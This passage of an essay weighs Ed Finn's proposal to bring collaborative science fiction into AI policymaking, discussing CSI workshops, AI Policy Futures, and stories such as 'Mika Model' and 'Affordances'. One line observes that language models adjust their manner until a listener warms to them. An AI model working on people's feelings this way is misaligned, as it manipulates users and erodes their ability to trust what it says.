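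The experiment shows what students imagine when asked, but it can't show that asking makes them better at imagining, because it had no comparison group and nobody tested the students before and after. An exercise that Finn described to Johnston has teams work out the missing part, which is how to reach the future they imagine. A team imagines complete success ten to fifteen years away, then a turning point five to seven years away that would prove it was on course, and then a small step it could take now. A teacher could give half a class these instructions and the other half the Swiss ones, and see which half explained how its imagined future came about.

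### Who gets to imagine

Finn's claim is political as well as psychological. He contrasts a future in which many more people feel invited to imagine with one defined by "the tiny sliver of humanity" who can already make their stories about tomorrow come true. He wants the displaced and disenfranchised to take part, and admits that this may disadvantage people who benefit from the status quo.

That contrast is a problem for the idea of training. Anasuya Sengupta, who co-directs the campaign group Whose Knowledge?, told Potts and Facer that there is no crisis of imagination, only "a crisis of whose imagination". If she is right, people outside the sliver already have ideas but lack the power to act on them. A workshop can let them practice imagining a fairer hiring system, but the employer still decides which software to use.

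Some remedies give absent people a voice without training anybody first. Finn cites work by Yoshio Kamijo and his collaborators, who found that groups think much further ahead when someone in the room speaks for future generations. Governments could adopt this practice fairly easily, since it is a change to the rules of a meeting. Milkoreit told the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's researchers that political institutions usually have no unit responsible for imagination.

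People who practice imagining the future don't necessarily think about government. Masters and Hernandez interviewed 64 people, including Finn, many of whom work on hopeful visions of the future. Nearly all thought such visions mattered tremendously, but few saw governance as critical to the futures they described or had thought about how to improve democracy. If even people who do this work rarely focus on governance, the organizers of a public exercise about AI probably need to ask participants directly who makes the rules.

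### Better by whose standard

Finn prefers hopeful stories partly because policymaking already concentrates on what could go wrong. He argues that dystopias give society plenty of yardsticks for futures it doesn't want, but that it has very few "protopian yardsticks" for measuring progress. Hopeful stories also let experts speak more freely. Because everyone knows the stories are make-believe, experts at his centre's workshops have described changes they would never dare to propose in a journal article.

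*Looking Beyond the Ghost Scenario* (2025) is a friendly reply to Finn in Issues in Science and Technology by an associate fellow of Oxford's Saïd Business School, who also called Finn's article "excellent" on the blog Mechanical Dolphin. The reply objects that a world that "keeps getting better" has to get better by some standard, and that protopia assumes today's standard will still be adequate.

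The letter's Oxford writer borrows the term "ghost scenario" from Rafael Ramírez and Trudi Lang. Every policy has a ghost scenario, the set of assumptions it rests on about the world in which it will operate. Policymakers often hold these assumptions without noticing. To expose them, the writer recommends "manufactured hindsight", which means inventing several futures and asking how people in each would judge the choices and values of the present. Without it, officials appointed to represent future generations might become "Ministers for the Ghost Scenario", defending people who resemble us more than they resemble our descendants.

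A hospital might require a doctor to approve every diagnosis an AI system makes, which looks like a sensible safeguard today. People in the future might be grateful that their grandparents kept it, or appalled at how many patients died because a tired doctor overruled a better machine. A protopian story in which the safeguard works a little better each year would never lead readers to ask whether keeping it was right.

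Finn's rule that two or three futures are better than one, which the letter praises, is a partial answer. Comparing futures can expose assumptions about circumstances, such as who owns the AI system or whether the hospital still exists. But the rule asks for "especially hopeful futures", and three hopeful futures written by the same group will probably share the same idea of hope. He would need to add at least one future whose inhabitants think we wanted the wrong things.

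Finn's approach already includes something close to manufactured hindsight. He admires Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, set in a society with a radically different idea of gender, because it lets readers look back at their own world "from a strange new horizon". Neither method completely frees us from our present perspective, since we invent the people who judge us from 2056. A regulator who has to decide about the hospital this year must still use some standard, even if her successors will think it a poor one.

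## How fiction would enter AI policymaking

Finn wants officials, experts and writers to imagine futures together while a policy is still being developed. He says that "grounded, structured acts of speculation" should become part of every policy process.

### The workshop

CSI usually starts with a workshop lasting a day or two, where small teams do what it calls worldbuilding. The teams, which might include engineers, social scientists, artists and fiction writers, first choose a few big ideas that will shape a particular future. Finn's example in Issues in Science and Technology is a city like Phoenix in 2050 that has switched to renewable energy using highly centralised equipment in urban areas. This is already quite specific, since a central plant has different owners and neighbours from rooftop panels. The team then works out a timeline, the important people, places and technologies,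 and the points of friction. It may also sketch characters and a plot.

Over the next few weeks, each participant typically contributes a short story, an essay based on technical expertise, or a piece of art. CSI's staff edit these into a book or similar publication that explores several futures on one theme. They hope it will start further debate.

In *Collaborative imagination*, Finn and Wylie (2021) used three case studies to build a framework for this kind of teamwork, covering how to create the right conditions, define the process and shape the results. But Eschrich, Finn and Wylie write in *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment* (2026) that how they develop and edit each piece varies even within a project, depending on what the contributor needs. An agency that wanted to copy CSI would therefore have no fixed procedure to follow. If its workshop failed, it would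 be hard to tell whether the method was at fault or the agency lacked good editors.

Finn also offers six "rules for speculators". He tells them to mix kinds of knowledge, including local and Indigenous knowledge, and to build detailed worlds whose characters have real problems. They should imagine as a team, across ideological divides as well as disciplines. They should also learn from history, explore two or three futures, and have fun. He is serious about the last rule because he thinks people have to feel differently about the future before they will try to change it.

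### What a story adds to a report

Finn thinks a story contains a working causal model. Its author has to decide how the imagined world works, and a reader who has learned its rules can apply them to situations the story doesn't cover. Suppose an AI system in a story rejects a woman's benefit claim. The writer has to decide whether a human reviews her appeal, how long that takes and how she pays the rent meanwhile. A reader can then ask what would happen to her neighbour, who doesn't speak the language of the form. A report could cover these details too, but its author can skip them by writing "with appropriate human oversight".

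The weakness of this kind of model is that the author controls the result. A computer simulation can surprise its builder with an outcome nobody wanted. A story can surprise its writer too, but the writer can always change the ending. If the woman in the story wins her appeal, an official still can't infer from that how often real claimants would win. Officials can use the story to identify which questions need answers, but somebody then has to collect the evidence.

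Finn is more convincing when he says that a story gives specialists something to argue over together. He complains that engineers say they aren't experts in ethics and philosophers can't follow the datasheet. He compares a story to a furnished room. Once a writer has described a couch, everybody can discuss where it should go. Neal Stephenson told him that a good story could save hours of meetings and PowerPoint.

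Experts feel freer when they are making things up, but their ideas are also easier to dismiss. An economist can propose abolishing a whole agency in a story without risking their reputation, but a minister can easily ignore the proposal because it is fiction.

### AI Policy Futures

Finn applied these ideas to AI through AI Policy Futures, the 2018 project with New America's Open Technology Institute. Kevin Bankston, who directed the institute and co-directed the project, promised a "mini-think tank" of AI experts, policy specialists and science fiction writers. In New America's launch announcement, he said the goal was to help people make better decisions about how to design, use and regulate AI.

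The project surveyed AI in fiction and then led to six commissioned stories on intelligence and justice in 2019 and 2020, each with a response essay.

The announcement named no bill, agency or pending decision that the stories were supposed to inform, and it listed none of the six initial advisory board members as working for a legislature or regulator. That probably gave the writers more freedom, but it also meant that no official was waiting for the results.

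### A robot asks for a lawyer

Finn's main example of a story that taught an expert something is Paolo Bacigalupi's "Mika Model", from 2016, which predates AI Policy Futures. In the story, a company called Executive Pleasures leases out humanlike sex robots. One of them walks into a police station carrying her owner's severed head, asks for a lawyer, and says he tortured her. Detective Rivera has to work out whether she is a murderer or a faulty product.

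Calo explained in *When a Robot Kills, Is It Murder or Product Liability?* why neither answer is easy. Murder requires intent, and it is unclear whether a machine can have any. If the robot was defective, the company could be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it took reasonable care. But the company might argue that the owner misused the robot, or that nobody could have foreseen the killing. Calo thought the company might escape liability this time but lose if another robot killed someone.

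He had missed the connection between the murder charge and the request for a lawyer. Nelson (2016), in *When a Robot Kills*, quotes him as seeing "a fundamental similarity" between asking whether a robot can be responsible for murder and asking whether it should have rights. Reactor's *Paolo Bacigalupi Uses Fiction and Law to Debate Whether Robots Are Capable* (2016) gives more of his reasoning. A person who has rights also has a duty to respect other people's. We can say that a driverless car caused an accident without thinking that it had any duties. But if we say that Mika is truly responsible for a murder, we treat her as having duties, which makes her a candidate for rights as well, including the right to a lawyer.

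Bacigalupi's story prompted this insight by putting the confession and the request in the same scene. Calo planned to teach the story in his law classes, according to ABA Journal's *Law prof ponders*. The law has ways around the problem, though. Prosecutors can charge a corporation with a crime, and the corporation can hire a defence lawyer, without anyone supposing that it feels pain. A court could perhaps treat Mika the same way, without deciding whether she suffers.

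Courts deal with murder and product liability after somebody has died. A regulator would also need to know who approved the robot for sale, whether the company had to report earlier incidents, and who may examine the machine afterwards. One scene is relevant to the last question: the company's lawyer destroys Mika's processor in front of the detective, and probably the best evidence with it. An official could draw from this scene a sensible rule requiring manufacturers to preserve a system's records after a death.

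"Mika Model" is an odd choice to support Finn's wider method. Calo was reacting to a finished story, so his reaction offers little evidence about workshops. The story is also bleak, and its killer robot is one of the old nightmares Finn complains about, though it may show that experts can learn from those too.

A later exercise at Stanford ruled out such stories. *Stories for the Future 2024* (Levent, 2025) describes how 11 filmmakers and AI researchers spent a day and a half turning research papers into written scenes. Every scene had to include AI, but none could be about AI as a threat or about whether an AI is a person, and "Mika Model" would have broken both of those restrictions.

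### Government by machine

Yudhanjaya Wijeratne's "The State Machine", which Future Tense published in September 2020, is closer to ordinary politics. An AI system takes in public opinion, writes laws and regularly amends the constitution. Politicians still perform their duties, but only as a formality. According to Future Tense's *Make the Future Great Again* (2020), the main character is a graduate student writing a thesis on how the system evolved from a video game through many versions. The thesis is a clever way to fit an institution's history into a short story, and it lets the reader see how people might hand over power gradually, without ever deciding to.

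In Slate's *Under the Gaze of Big Mother* (2020), the machine-learning expert S.B. Divya discussed a story in which a governing machine looks after its citizens. It sends out small robots with flowers, and takes stricter measures when it thinks they are necessary. Divya found this benevolence plausible but rejected the idea that such a system would govern better than people do. Divya argued that its designers would build their biases into it. Even if it outgrew those biases, citizens would learn to game it, and it would end up with democracy's problems, including demagogues and weak protection for minorities. The machine in the story recognises that it won't always choose well, so Divya asked why anyone should prefer it. Divya also worried that a caretaker that never ages or makes room for a successor would produce a stagnant society.

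These are good questions about whether machine government is desirable. Divya's essay is less useful to an official who must decide next year whether software may draft regulations or rank benefit claims. It doesn't discuss who could audit the system, how a citizen could appeal its decisions, or who would have the legal power to switch it off.

Cory Doctorow's "Affordances" (2019) is about a technology that police forces already use. EFF, the digital rights group that Doctorow advises, describes it as a series of scenes about facial recognition whose central characters have more and more power: a refugee child, an activist filming at the US-Mexican border, a Black police officer in Miami and the head of a facial recognition company. In the story, poorly paid climate refugees check the system's errors from an overseas office, while copyright bots remove the activists' videos of abuses. An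 official reading it would learn to ask about the error-checkers and the copyright rules, which a report on the accuracy of facial recognition could easily omit. Of the three stories, "Affordances" comes closest to the kind of AI that Finn says people overlook.

### Looking for an effect on policy

No AI law, agency practice or official decision is known to have changed because of a CSI project, and the centre doesn't claim that any has. Eschrich and colleagues say they make no claims about "efficacy in shaping policy outcomes", which would require systematic data.

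NASA funded a CSI collection on space exploration, the National Science Foundation supported one on solar power, and a collection about communities that might store spent nuclear fuel was part of a larger project for the Department of Energy. The agencies evidently see some use in the method, but none of the three collections was about AI. The nearest thing to official work on AI in Finn's CV is a chapter on AI myths, written with Suren Jayasuriya for a 2023 UNESCO handbook for journalism teachers.

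There is some evidence that fiction affects individual officials. In *Connecting Science Fiction to Science Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Avital Percher, who worked on data and analytics at a federal science agency, says that Nnedi Okorafor's *Binti* changed how Percher talks about data and became "part of my moral compass". In the book, scholars return a museum piece after learning that it was taken by violence. This change in Percher's thinking is the kind Finn values most. But it came from reading a published book, which costs much less than running a workshop, and Percher does not connect it to any particular decision.

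On 20 February 2025, Issues in Science and Technology held an online discussion of Finn's proposal. The panel included Will Hurd, a former congressman who had become an executive at CHAOS Industries, and Cole Donovan, a former assistant director at the White House science office. Hurd seems to have suggested that AI could free up time for people to spend together, because several comments in the chat transcript respond to that point. One attendee raised a very good "traffic jam" question without needing a story to think of it. She wondered whether people would really get that time back or just fill it with more work.

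In the chat, David Guston, who has edited a book with Finn, said he had been trying to get the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to consider the role of science fiction in science and technology policy. He said its staff were open to the idea, but someone would have to find the money to commission a white paper.

Yadav (2024) makes almost the same proposal as Finn in *Science Fiction as the Blueprint*, a brief for India's Observer Research Foundation. The brief recommends science fiction as a tool for anticipating the effects of AI and draws on cases where it influenced real products. Those cases offer little support for using fiction in policymaking, because writing a rule is very different from inventing a product.

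Using the method in "every policy process" is also too much to ask. Finn is right that the payments to writers are "pocket change" beside research budgets, but officials' time is scarce. Routine amendments don't need two days of worldbuilding, and an agency responding to an AI incident this week can't wait for an anthology. The method makes most sense early, when an agency faces a new kind of system and hasn't yet settled on its options. Finn doesn't say at what stage the workshop should happen or what officials would have to do with the results. Without some duty to respond to them, an agency could hold the workshop and still write the rule it had already planned.

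### Plausible enough

Nick Diakopoulos writes scenarios as part of his research on how to govern AI before its effects are obvious. He calls them "related but not exactly sci-fi" and has used them to get people to think about the values behind their reactions to a technology. In the chat, he said that plausibility was a frequent problem and asked how to keep a story "grounded *enough*".

Finn wants policy futures to be technically plausible, but a strict test of plausibility would exclude much of what he hopes to find. If a panel of experts must approve every development, the stories will contain only what those experts already expect. In Vector's *Adventures in Science Fiction Prototyping* (2023), a practitioner who uses fiction to think about the oceans attacks "the cult of plausibility" for a similar reason. More research can remove some uncertainties, but other changes will still surprise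 scientists.

A story can also get the technology wrong and still raise the right question. Calo noted in 2016 that engineers could explain how hard it would be to build a Mika. Language models can now do much of what makes her unsettling, which is to adjust their manner until the listener warms to them. They do this without a body, so the legal problem doesn't depend on her having one. A policymaker would go wrong only by treating the story as a forecast of what would arrive and when.

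### When a good story misleads

Good stories can make unlikely futures seem probable. Each detail a writer adds makes a scenario less likely, because one more thing has to come true, but readers often find the detailed version more believable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. This is a serious problem for speculative specificity, because the same details that show who maintains a machine also make its arrival seem more certain. Fiction can also create false confidence by making difficult work look easy. In the chat, Zachary Pirtle recalled NASA veterans complaining that science fiction does this to space, which leaves people with less sympathy for the real engineers.

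Officials may also misread the fiction they borrow from. For example, the European Parliament mentioned Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in a 2017 resolution on robots. EUIdeas' *Science Fiction and AI* (2021) points out that Asimov often showed the laws leading to disasters and moral dilemmas, so they were partly a criticism of such rules. It warns that lawmakers who pick out phrases from fiction can do lasting harm, because the origin story people tell about a body of law can affect regulation for centuries.

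Finn's best protection against readers mistaking a story for a prediction is to use several stories on the same theme that end differently. A response essay can also challenge a story's premise, as Divya's did. Policymakers already rely on stories, such as the constituent's case a senator describes at a hearing or the unstated picture of the future behind an official forecast, and readers at least know that "The State Machine" is made up.

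Fiction can help policymakers notice consequences they had overlooked, which is a good reason to use it, but not a reason to trust it about probabilities. An agency could use stories to list such consequences, then ask people who hadn't worked on the stories to estimate how likely each one was. Fiction's persuasive power would still be useful for getting the public interested. Richard Cupitt mentioned in the chat that Argentina's nuclear regulator received many more inquiries when HBO's *Chernobyl* first aired there. This is only an anecdote, but a frightening story can benefit a regulator that answers the public's questions well.

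### Who comes to the workshop

People who agree to spend two days inventing a future probably enjoy doing so. At one of the science fiction happy hours that Percher organised in Washington, most of the dozen or so guests worked in science or policy and were already passionate about the genre. Such a group may readily imagine a new technology without soon noticing that some people don't want it. Their praise for the method is also weak evidence that it works, since they may simply have enjoyed it.

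Finn can reply that ordinary policymaking has the same fault, since lobbyists and trade associations also choose to take part. He does ask for people from different disciplines and ideologies, but inviting a wider range of people doesn't help much if only enthusiasts accept.

At the Issues event, Joal Stein said the Collective Intelligence Project, which seeks public input on AI, was instead recruiting science fiction authors to write short stories and scenario-based questions for a representative sample of the global public, with the aim of steering AI policy. Such a sample would address self-selection among respondents and could reveal disagreements that a workshop in Arizona would miss. Diakopoulos noted that visions of the future vary around the world.

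However, the public would be reacting to futures chosen by professional authors, and Finn wants people to invent their own. People in a representative sample can say which of three AI-run welfare offices they prefer, but they may never get to suggest a fourth. An agency could combine the two approaches by choosing workshop members by lot, as courts choose jurors, and paying them. Some members would dislike science fiction, and their objections would be worth hearing before anyone wrote the story.
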